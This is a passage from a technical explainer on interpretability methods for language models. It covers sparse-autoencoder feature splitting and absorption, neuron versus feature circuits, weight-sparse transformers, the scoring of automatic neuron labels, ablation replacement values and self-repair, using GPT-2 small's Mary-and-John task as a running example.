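Other features in the larger SAEs were versions of features that the smaller ones already had, which is called feature splitting. In an earlier study, a feature for base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters) became three features in a larger SAE, covering letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also merge as the SAE grows. A small SAE might have one feature for "blue" and one for "square", while a larger one has a feature for "blue square".

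The sparsity penalty encourages this merging. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have perpendicular decoder vectors of length 1 and are both active at strength 1. Together they add 2 to the penalty. A single vector of length 1 for "blue square" can reconstruct the same activation at a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, which lowers the penalty by about 30%. TopK creates a similar incentive, since the merged feature takes one of the $k$ places instead of two.

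To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a first. They described 49,152 features using 2,304 simpler ones, with about four active for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The simpler features explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so they lost much of the original detail. Still, a language model given only descriptions of the simpler features picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time.

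Feature absorption is a related problem, and Arora and colleagues list it among their reasons for preferring neurons. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for first names and a specific one for "Mary". The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by including the general direction in the specific feature's decoder vector, so that the general feature stays off whenever "Mary" appears. The general feature would still activate on almost every other name and be labeled "first names", so a researcher who saw it inactive on "Mary" could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Mary as a first name.

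The opposite problem is duplication. Goodfire often found "echo" features that activate on similar inputs, which makes sense because two features at half strength cost the same penalty as one at full strength. Turning one of them up was usually enough to encourage a behaviour, but preventing the behaviour often meant turning down several. A user who ablates one echo and sees little change may therefore dismiss something that matters. (Later parts of the model could also be compensating for the loss, as Goodfire points out.)

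The features learned also depend on the random numbers at the start of training. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) showed this by retraining transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP layer, from a different random start. In transcoders with about 32,000 features, 30% of the features had a strong match in another run, compared with only about 2% in those with a million.

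Features are still useful, because ablating one changes the model's activation in a definite way and the resulting change in output is real. But a statement such as "the model uses these 12 features to choose the name" depends on the dictionary, since another dictionary might divide the same computation into 5 features or 30. Neuronpedia hosts several sets of features for GPT-2 small, including one made to study feature splitting, so a user can check without code whether a feature has a counterpart in another set. An explanation that holds in more than one dictionary deserves more confidence than one tested with only a single SAE.

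### Whether neurons would do as well

Neurons have none of these problems. They are part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error, and nobody has to train or choose a dictionary. Researchers objected that neurons were hard to interpret and that circuits made of them were too large. Arora and colleagues weakened the objection about size by finding that about 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement.

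The test used pairs of sentence openings, one with a singular subject and one with a plural. The pairs followed four sentence patterns, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each pattern, the team used 300 pairs to rank the neurons or features and 40 new pairs to test the result. They kept the highest-ranked ones, set the others to their average activations and measured how much of the original logit difference between the verb forms remained. They also ablated only the highest-ranked ones to see whether the preference disappeared. The comparison covered SAEs for MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream.

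The team's choice of method for ranking neurons made a large difference. They first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between one sentence's activations and the other's, and SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons. The gap closed when they switched to RelP, which makes the scores less erratic by treating attention weights, normalisation scales and part of each neuron's nonlinear function as fixed numbers during the backward pass. Some of the apparent advantage of features had therefore come from poor scoring of neurons. The Transformer Debugger estimates total effect from an ordinary gradient at a single point, so its rankings may well make neurons look worse than they are.

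Small circuits can still be hard to read. In a second experiment, the team traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The software found 257 neurons with high scores, and the researchers sorted 23 whose descriptions made sense into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group produced the capitals of other states. These results are good evidence that those neurons do roughly what their descriptions suggest. But more than 200 high-scoring neurons remain unexplained, and the researchers say that such circuits still have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

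Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons and learned features can give such similar results because many of the features are nearly the same as individual neurons. In 13 publicly available transcoders, they looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. These features were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for around half of all feature activations in the later layers. They were also much more likely than other features to recur in a second training run.

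The same researchers also kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer, after training a small linear correction for the output. This changed the model's predictions less than replacing the layer with a transcoder did, even though the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Apparently, some of what transcoders learn to reconstruct has little effect on the model's behavior.

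There is still a decent case for features, mostly because they are easier to interpret. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) compared 100 random SAE features with 100 random MLP neurons and found the features significantly easier to interpret. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that this depends on how active the neuron is. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were considerably harder to interpret across their full range. A neuron that is only moderately active on the Mary sentence could therefore be hard to interpret even if its top-activating texts look clear.

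Features are also better than neurons at picking out very specific things. Across 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature had the phrase in its top-activating text 76% of the time. For neurons in ordinary models, the figure was close to zero.

Circuits made of neurons also vary a great deal between prompts, and features may not fix this. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of neurons for each example of a task. The neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit. For attention heads and whole MLP layers, the figure was about 80 to 90%. Most of the top neurons for one sentence are therefore likely to be missing from the list for the next. Li and Subramani also have preliminary evidence that using features instead of neurons doesn't restore the consistency.

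It is also unclear how far the favorable results for neurons apply to GPT-2 small. Llama and the other recent models in these studies use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two signals. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design may partly explain why their neuron circuits are so compact. GPT-2 small uses the older kind of MLP, without gating. In the Transformer Debugger, the reasonable approach is to run a prompt with both neurons and features, and to treat the features as an aid to interpretation rather than as the model's real parts.

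Another practical advantage of neurons is that they stay available as long as the model does. Goodfire had retired its public SAE interface and the accompanying API by February 2026, so anyone who built an explanation from its features would now need to obtain the same SAE elsewhere to repeat the work.

### Training a model to have readable circuits

Researchers use SAEs to interpret a model after it has been trained. OpenAI has also tried training models whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it much harder for the model to spread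 a concept over many neurons.

The models learned to write Python code, and the researchers gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they trained a set of on–off switches to find the smallest part of the model that could still do the task, with everything else held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those from an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

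One task is to close a piece of quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. (They count neurons, attention channels and individual entries of the residual stream as parts.) It works in two steps:

1. At the opening mark, the first MLP layer produces two signals. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
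2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. The sign of the copied signal determines which mark the model predicts.

This account does not depend on an approximate reconstruction, because the connections are the model's own weights. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections between its main pieces and the rest of the network, so even here the same pieces probably do other jobs on other text. The team chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple, and interpreting each one took about one researcher-day.

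Another of the three circuits passed a more demanding test. The model appears to choose between closing a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. If this account is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake when the researchers tested it on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for a circuit than reproducing the examples used to find it.

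Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, fewer than GPT-2 small has, without losing interpretability. Harder tasks also gave messier circuits, with concepts still spread over several parts. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model.

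The researchers also tried to use sparse training to explain an existing model. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks called bridges to translate activations between them at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and sent the change across the bridge. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close with a single mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. These are early results on a four-layer model, and it is again uncertain whether an explanation translated through the bridges is true of the original model.

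*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined the remaining weights one at a time and found that a substantial fraction have an understandable role on their own, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. People who don't write code can explore one of OpenAI's sparse models in a viewer on Neuronpedia, though it covers only the MLP layers and comes with a warning that the work isn't fully validated.

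## Labels that say what a component responds to

To find out what a neuron near the top of the Transformer Debugger's table was responding to, the user opens the neuron's page. Pages of this kind show the texts that activate the component most strongly, the tokens it promotes (found with the same translation into vocabulary that LM-Debugger uses) and a machine-written label. The label is the quickest to read but the least reliable, because it is a guess from a small sample of text.

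### Texts, tokens and a label

The three sorts of evidence can conflict. On Neuronpedia, the label "technical terms and acronyms, especially related to information technology and data management" gives a poor idea of the feature it describes. The feature's strongest activation, 8.13, is on the start of "IGNOU", the name of an Indian university. The next two are on the starts of "degaussed" and "invocations", and "forklift", "brick" and "dishwasher" appear further down. Six of the ten strongest activations fall on the first piece of a longer word, which the label doesn't mention. The promoted tokens are mostly closing punctuation, such as a bracket followed by a full stop.

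### One model explains, another predicts

Most automatic labels descend from a method that OpenAI published in 2023 as *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure, which goes as follows for each neuron:

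1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most.
2. Show GPT-4 tokens from these texts with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the explanation to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with text whose activations it can't see. The simulator predicts an activation from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

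The score is the correlation between the two. With $a_t$ for the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ for the predicted one, and bars for averages,

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2\;\sum_t(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron's activations, and 0 means that they don't track them at all. Large activations affect the score most. For example, a neuron might have activations of 9, 0, 0, 0 and 3 on the words "Mary went to the store". A label that mentions only names might lead the simulator to predict 6, 0, 0, 0 and 0. That label would score 0.94 even though it misses the response to "store".

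Even so, most of the labels for GPT-2 XL scored badly. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, reached 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered that a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. In a sample of 400 neurons, the average was 0.160, as Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Scores fell in later layers and in larger models. The neurons themselves were part of the problem. OpenAI also searched layer 10 for combinations of neurons that were easy to explain, and these averaged 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. (The search aimed directly at a high score, so some of that gap was inevitable.)

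### Why the debugger's simulator returns zeros

The Transformer Debugger can write and score new labels, but its scoring is worse than that of the original 2023 simulator, which relied on a shortcut to predict activations for an entire text in one pass. The prompt contained the whole text with a placeholder after each token, and OpenAI's servers returned the probability that the model gave to each number at each placeholder. The simulator then averaged the numbers, weighted by probability, to get the predicted activation for each token.

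OpenAI's production models no longer return probabilities for tokens in the prompt. The debugger's default simulator therefore prompts the model to repeat the whole text with a predicted activation for each token. According to the *Activation Server* page, this is much slower and less reliable, since the model may break the required format or miscopy the text. For many requests, the simulator logs an error and returns zero for every token.

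A user who doesn't read the log could mistake these zeros for a result. If the simulator fails on every text, the predictions never vary and the correlation is undefined. If it fails on only some texts, the zeros enter the score as real predictions. They lower the score on texts where the component fires, but look accurate on random texts where it doesn't fire. The fault affects only new scores, and users can still read the labels OpenAI had already stored.

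### What a high score is worth

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited 300 of OpenAI's best labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, all of which had scored at least 0.8. They wrote new sentences containing things that each label covers, and searched a large collection of text for other things that activated the neuron. Neurons fired in 64% of the cases where they should have according to their labels, and only 50% of all firings were on something the label covered. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences. The audit is strict because it counts any activation above zero as firing.

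Huang and colleagues show how a wrong label can get a perfect score. A neuron that fires only on "2000" might be labeled "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's scoring used five texts that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. The top texts all contain "2000", so the error shows up only if a random text contains "2001". If 1% of texts contain "2001", the label gets a perfect score about 95% of the time.

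More recent work suggests that the choice of example texts strongly affects the scores of individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. With the simulation score described above, a new random draw of example texts changed the ranking of features almost completely. The ten best-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would produce. Rewording the label made little difference. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so the problem is easy to miss in a published table, but a user choosing between two components relies on the individual scores.

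Many newer scores use a cheaper test called fuzzing. The software marks some tokens in a text, and a language model judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. Chen examined Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The language models reached an accuracy of 83.8%, with active and inactive texts weighted equally. A rule that ignored the label and only counted the marks reached 96.9%, because the software had marked more tokens in texts where the feature was inactive. That rule used the number of marks in the inactive texts, but a similar rule without that number still reached 90.5%.

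The language models may not have used this clue. When Chen rebuilt the tests without it, the one original scorer available for retesting did just as well. Even so, a score of 84% is weak evidence that the label is right if a rule that doesn't use the label can score 97%. Chen also found that at least one scorer does use the label. On freshly cut passages, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

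### Below the strongest activations

The debugger's labels describe what makes a component activate most strongly, which may not be what it was responding to in the user's prompt. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) sometimes found that the neurons behind a behaviour had activations well below those in their top-activating texts, so the labels might not apply. A user can check for this by comparing the component's activation in the prompt with the numbers on its page. If the activation is 8 in the top texts and 1 in the prompt, the relevant texts are those with activations near 1, if the page shows any.

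Johnny Lin, who created Neuronpedia, encountered the limits of top texts in January 2024 while exploring the sparse features that OpenAI had released for GPT-2 small. Lin searched for the colour red by typing "red". The top result fired on the token "red" wherever it occurred, including inside "Credentials", and only about 35% of its activations concerned the colour. Lin then searched with the sentence "My favorite color is red." and found a feature that GPT-4 had labelled as the colour adjective "red", but this feature also fired on "rediscovered" and "redraw".

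OpenAI had stored only 20 top texts for each feature, and they were often near-duplicates. One feature's 20 texts all peaked on "love", and GPT-4 labelled it accordingly. When Lin replaced "love" with "like", the feature did not fire, but it did with "hate". It may have been responding to strong feeling, whether positive or negative, which the 20 texts did not show.

### What fires a component and what it does

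An accurate description of when a component fires can still leave out its effect. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be preparing the model to start the next word with a capital letter or might be counting sentences. Similarly, the label "personal names" would fit both a neuron that promotes a name and one that suppresses it. The sign of the debugger's direct effect shows which name the component favoured on this prompt.

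*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on text about business and financial competition and promotes words related to war. It takes both facts to suggest its likely role, producing phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". To see how often labels fail to describe such effects, the researchers turned features up while a model wrote text, then had a second language model pick which of three sets of text matched a feature's label. For features from the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, the second model was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on top texts and 56.5% with labels based on promoted tokens, compared with 33% for guessing. Labels based on top texts were better for predicting what activates a feature, and labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall.

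Huang and colleagues got a worse result for neuron labels. In one kind of test, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" and set selected neurons to the values they had for the year 2000. If those neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by measuring their activations on the relevant words did much better. It therefore makes sense to look at activations before labels when choosing which neurons to switch off.

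### Trained explainers and several labels per neuron

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, improved the labels by generating many candidates and keeping the best. For each neuron of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained to describe neurons wrote 25 descriptions, and a small trained simulator scored them on text that the describing model hadn't seen. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. In one set of five descriptions, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments including "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

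Transluce labelled all 458,752 MLP neurons at about $0.046 each, or roughly $21,000. It wrote separate labels for positive and negative activations, since neurons in Llama's gated MLPs can have either. One neuron is strongly positive on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. On a sample of neurons, the automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and labels written by people scored 0.55. This is a large improvement on 2023, but Transluce had selected its labels by the same kind of score, so the comparison probably favours them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead trains an explainer for sparse features, starting from Neuronpedia's existing labels.

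A single label still can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives such neurons several labels. GPT-4o drafts broad explanations from the texts that activate the neuron most and splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #". The software then groups conditions with similar meanings and takes one from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each one for up to five rounds, guided by how well earlier versions predicted the neuron's activations. The neurons tested in Llama 3.1 8B ended up with about five labels each, and those in Gemma-2-2B with two or three.

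The rewriting raised the average score in every layer tested, for instance from 0.453 to 0.508 in an early layer of Llama. However, the only scored comparison is with the same method without the rewriting, so it isn't clear how much using several labels helps. The method also groups pieces of GPT-4o's descriptions, not the activations, and different descriptions may refer to the same behaviour. One Llama neuron received three labels that look like guesses at a single meaning: the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for an institution, and the names of towns anywhere in the world.

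### Testing a label on new text

A label should be treated as a hypothesis and tested on text that wasn't used to write it. Lin tested a more promising feature, whose top texts all used "red" as a colour, by copying one of those texts into Neuronpedia's test box and changing "red" to "crimson". The feature still fired, though more weakly, which is good evidence that it responds to the colour as well as to the token.

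Gur-Arieh and colleagues automate a similar check. A language model reads only the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. A user can write ten such sentences in a few minutes. The sentences that shouldn't activate the component are more informative if they are near misses. For a label about the colour red, a sentence containing "rediscovered" is a much better test than one about tax law.

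For the sentence about Mary and John, the context matters more than the marked word. A neuron active on the final "to" might have top texts full of "to" and "for", and a label such as "prepositions". To test that label, the user can keep "to" and change what comes before it. If the neuron fires on "to" after "John gave a drink" but not after "John walked", it responds to more than the preposition. The user can then swap the two names throughout the sentence to see whether the neuron responds differently to Mary and John or only to the fact that somebody is about to receive something.

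## Switching neurons and heads off

The scores in the Transformer Debugger's table come from one run of the model, so they are only estimates of what would happen without a given node. To measure the actual effect, the user switches the node off and runs the model again.

### A second run with one value changed

In the second run on the same sentence, the software replaces the node's activation $a_i$ with some other value $v$. The result is the fall in the logit difference:

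$$\text{drop}_i(v)=D-D(a_i\leftarrow v)$$

Here $D$ is the logit difference in the normal run, and $D(a_i\leftarrow v)$ is the difference after the change. If the logit difference between Mary and John falls from 3.6 to 2.6, the drop is 1.0, which means the node was raising Mary's logit relative to John's. A negative drop means it was lowering Mary's logit relative to John's. Unlike the direct effect, the drop includes the node's influence through later heads and MLPs.

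Mary's lead can shrink because "Mary" scores lower, because "John" scores higher, or because the change disrupted the model so badly that it no longer predicts a name. The lead alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so it helps to also check the list of top predictions.

The size of the drop also depends on how many positions the change covers. A code example on Transformer Circuits, Anthropic's interpretability site, sets one neuron to zero at every position in the text. The Transformer Debugger lists each node at a single position, so a neuron that matters at both "gave" and "to" could look weaker in the debugger than in Anthropic's example.

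The debugger replaces switched-off activations with zero, according to Starlog's *Inside Transformer Debugger*, an independent article about the tool. The estimated total effect is also based on replacement with zero, so a user can compare the measured drop directly with that estimate.

### Four replacement values

Zero is only one option, and the choice determines what the second run measures. Write $a_i(x)$ for the node's activation on prompt $x$.

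| Method | Replacement value $v$ | The "what if" question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What if the node wrote nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} a_i(x_k)$ over $n$ reference prompts | What if the node did what it does on average? |
| Resampling ablation | $a_i(x')$, with $x'$ picked at random | What if the node were responding to some other prompt? |
| Activation patching | $a_i(x^*)$, with $x^*$ picked on purpose | What if the node had seen this particular change to the prompt? |

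Wang and colleagues found that zeroing attention heads gave noisy results. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as if it were a constant. They used mean ablation instead, which removes what varies between the reference prompts and keeps what they share.

The choice of reference prompts therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names to remove the information that one name appears twice. An average over ordinary sentences of the Mary-and-John kind would have kept that information, because they all repeat a name. Wang and colleagues also averaged within one sentence template at a time, so that each position always had the same grammatical role.

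Mean ablation keeps what the prompts share, which can be an advantage. Diego Caples, who builds circuits from sparse features, gives the example of a task made up of computer code. The features that indicate Python are active on every example, so the circuit doesn't need to include them under mean ablation, whereas it would need them all under zero ablation.

An average can also be a value that the node never takes. A neuron that is at 0 on half of all prompts and 4 on the rest has an average of 2, and the later layers may not process a 2 sensibly. Resampling avoids this by always using a real activation. But a single draw pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, so researchers average the drop over many draws.

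Activation patching gives the user the most control. If $x^*$ is the same sentence with "Mary" as the repeated name, the patch tests whether the node carries information about which name repeats. Patching also works in reverse, as in the TransformerLens experiment that copied activations from the original prompts into altered ones. Wang and colleagues added a narrower version, path patching, in which only certain later parts of the model receive the new value and the rest still receive the old one.

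Setting an activation to zero can be a small change on one prompt and a drastic one on another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and write $\lambda$ for how much of the original signal is left: +1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation from the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the node no longer distinguishes the two. Suppose a neuron is at 3 on a true statement and at 1 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 2, so setting the neuron to zero gives $\lambda=-2$, which pushes the model further towards "false" than the false statement does. For a neuron at 0.5 on the true statement and −0.5 on the false one, zero is the midpoint.

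### A neuron that hardly changes

Two invented neurons show how much the effect of switching a neuron off can depend on the replacement value. Both have an activation of 2.6 at the final "to" in the Mary sentence, and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to Mary's lead. One, the steady neuron, is close to 2.5 on all sentences of this kind. The other, the selective neuron, is usually close to zero.

| | Steady neuron | Selective neuron |
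|---|---:|---:|
| Activation on the Mary sentence | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Average activation | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Activation on another sentence | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Drop with zero | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Drop with the average | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Drop with the other sentence's value | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Zero-ablating either neuron has the same effect. But the steady neuron would favor Mary almost as strongly in a sentence where the right answer was John, so it contributes a bias and carries almost no information about who received the drink. A user who saw only the zero-ablation result would have no reason to leave the steady neuron out of the circuit.

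Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a real group of neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The model answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz picked 12 neurons from two layers, based on how much zeroing them hurt the answer, and then zeroed each of the 4,096 possible subsets.

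The group of 12 neurons looked excellent by the usual standards. Zeroing all 12 cut the right option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no measurable effect. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up to almost exactly the effect of zeroing the whole group. Zeroing the same 12 also cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and separately with their average over other questions. Neither replacement changed the lead. The neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model's answer depends on them, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris. They might instead strengthen whichever option is already ahead. The strongest neuron was the same for all ten questions,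 even with the two options swapped, which suggests that its role is more general than favouring one letter.

A random-neuron control would never have revealed this. It rules out that any 12 neurons would do the same damage, but it can't rule out that the chosen 12 supply a constant that the model needs on every question. For that, the user has to keep the same neurons and give them values from other prompts. Yavuz's experiment is small and changes only the last position of each prompt, but one such group is enough to show that passing the random control proves little about content. (In a second study with different neurons, values from other prompts did about as much damage as zeros.)

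Sparse features have the same problem. In an informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, zeroing one attention head cut the activation of a feature for repeated words by 57%, but replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The experiment covered only one layer of one model, but a browser tool user who saw only the first result might conclude that the head and the feature had a one-to-one link.

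*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, uses another control that would suit language models. It compares switching off a block of the network with a meaningless change of the same size in the same place. If both do equal damage, little of the damage came from losing the block's content.

### Replacement values that do less damage

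Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can hurt the model's performance. It can delete information that the node carried, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. It can also insert false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing.

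To keep spoofing low, they search for the constant that harms the output least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(M(x;\,a_i\leftarrow v),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

$M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x;\,a_i\leftarrow v)$ is the output after replacing $a_i$ with $v$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The search for $v$ starts from the node's average and improves it by gradient descent over many prompts for one task.

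On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median component (an attention head or a whole MLP layer) did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeroing. The typical component therefore looks about nine times as important under zero ablation as under optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of this difference to spoofing, because the best constant contains no more information about the prompt than zero does.

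The definition guarantees the lower figures, so they don't really test the method. The rankings are better evidence. Li and Janson also replaced each component's value with its value from the same sentence using random names, which is probably the most careful option for this task. The ranking from these patches had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, about 0.83 with those from mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 with the one from zero ablation. A table sorted by zero-ablation drops could therefore put quite a few components in the wrong order.

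Optimal ablation also gave a sharper picture of where GPT-2 XL retrieves facts. In these experiments, Li and Janson hid the subject of a prompt, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then restored a few layers at a time to see how much of the right answer's probability came back. When they hid the subject with random noise, the usual method, the best group of five attention layers restored 20.2%. With an optimal constant it restored 42.6%, while a stretch of apparently unimportant layers fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. (Li and Janson also found that the choice of ablation changes how well a whole circuit scores.)

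Optimal ablation is less convenient for users of browser tools because somebody has to write code and train the constant separately for each task. Like mean ablation, it also doesn't measure the contribution of a signal that stays the same across prompts. Zeroing may therefore still be the right choice for studying how the model manages a task at all, rather than how it tells one prompt from another.

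A small prototype debugger takes a different approach, which its developers call cluster resampling. It runs on a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters that predicts Shakespeare one character at a time, and it builds circuits from sparse features. To test a handful of features, it does the following:

1. Keep those features at their values in the current prompt.
2. Search the stored training text for places where the same features had similar values.
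3. Fill in all the other features with their values from those places.
4. Check how far the model's output has moved, and average over several draws.

The replacement values are then consistent with what the kept features represent. Ordinary resampling mixes features from unrelated texts, and it damaged this model's performance so much that the developers couldn't reach their accuracy target with it. Cluster resampling roughly halved the size of the circuits. In one example, the circuit needed 20 features with cluster resampling and 59 with zero ablation, at nearly the same accuracy.

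However, part of the gain comes from asking a different question. Cluster resampling drops any feature whose value can be guessed from the remaining features, even though the model may still use it. The result is a good summary of the information at each layer, but not necessarily a list of the parts the model uses. The method is also slow because it compares each prompt with the whole training text, and the developers tested it mainly on three-character sequences.

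### Parts that make up for a missing one

Whichever of these methods is used, switching off the heads that produce a behaviour can leave it mostly intact. Wang and colleagues found three "name mover heads" in GPT-2 small, which attend to "Mary" from the final "to" and copy the name into the output. They expected knocking out all three to break the behaviour, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

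Other heads had taken over, and Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the most direct influence after the knockout, which they called backup name mover heads. In the normal run, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers. Two attended equally to both names and copied both, so their effects on the logit difference canceled out. The other two mostly copied the repeated name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the knockout, and the logit difference fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. The two teams used different prompts and kinds of ablation, so it isn't surprising that their results differ. With either result, a user who zeroed the three heads and saw Mary's lead barely move could easily conclude that the heads had little to do with the answer.

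This is called self-repair, and it occurs in more than one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied models recalling facts and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. Wang and colleagues had guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

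Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect head by head. If nothing compensates, replacing a head should lower the right token's logit by exactly as much as the head's own direct effect falls. Any shortfall is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair}=(\text{fall in the head's direct effect})-(\text{fall in the logit})$$

For example, if a head's direct effect falls by 1.0 and the logit falls by only 0.4, other parts of the model have repaired 0.6. Rushing and Nanda ran this test on Pythia-1B, an open research model, with a million tokens of ordinary text, and on other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was usually incomplete, leaving a small but noticeable change in the output.

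### Where the repair comes from

Some of the heads that Rushing and Nanda tested were in the last layer, with no later head or MLP, so only the final layer normalisation could compensate for removing them. If removing a head makes the final vector 5% shorter, the normalisation scales everything else up by about 5%. Suppose Mary's lead is 3.6 and the head provides 0.6 of it. The remaining 3.0 grows to about 3.16, so the measured drop is about 0.44 rather than 0.6.

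In larger tests, normalisation was a minor cause of the repair. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) splits the repair in GPT-2 XL into three parts. When the experimenters switched off ten of the heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss. Backup contributions from other heads and MLPs accounted for 0.51 of this. The rest came from normalisation and from suppressor heads, which normally lower the logit of a token the model is about to copy, but now had less of that signal to suppress. Normalisation never contributed more than 0.21 logits, however many heads the experimenters removed.

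Self-repair can also happen when nothing is deleted. In the same study, a smaller model kept its retrieval heads, but their weights were stored at such low precision that the heads worked badly, and the rest of the model still compensated.

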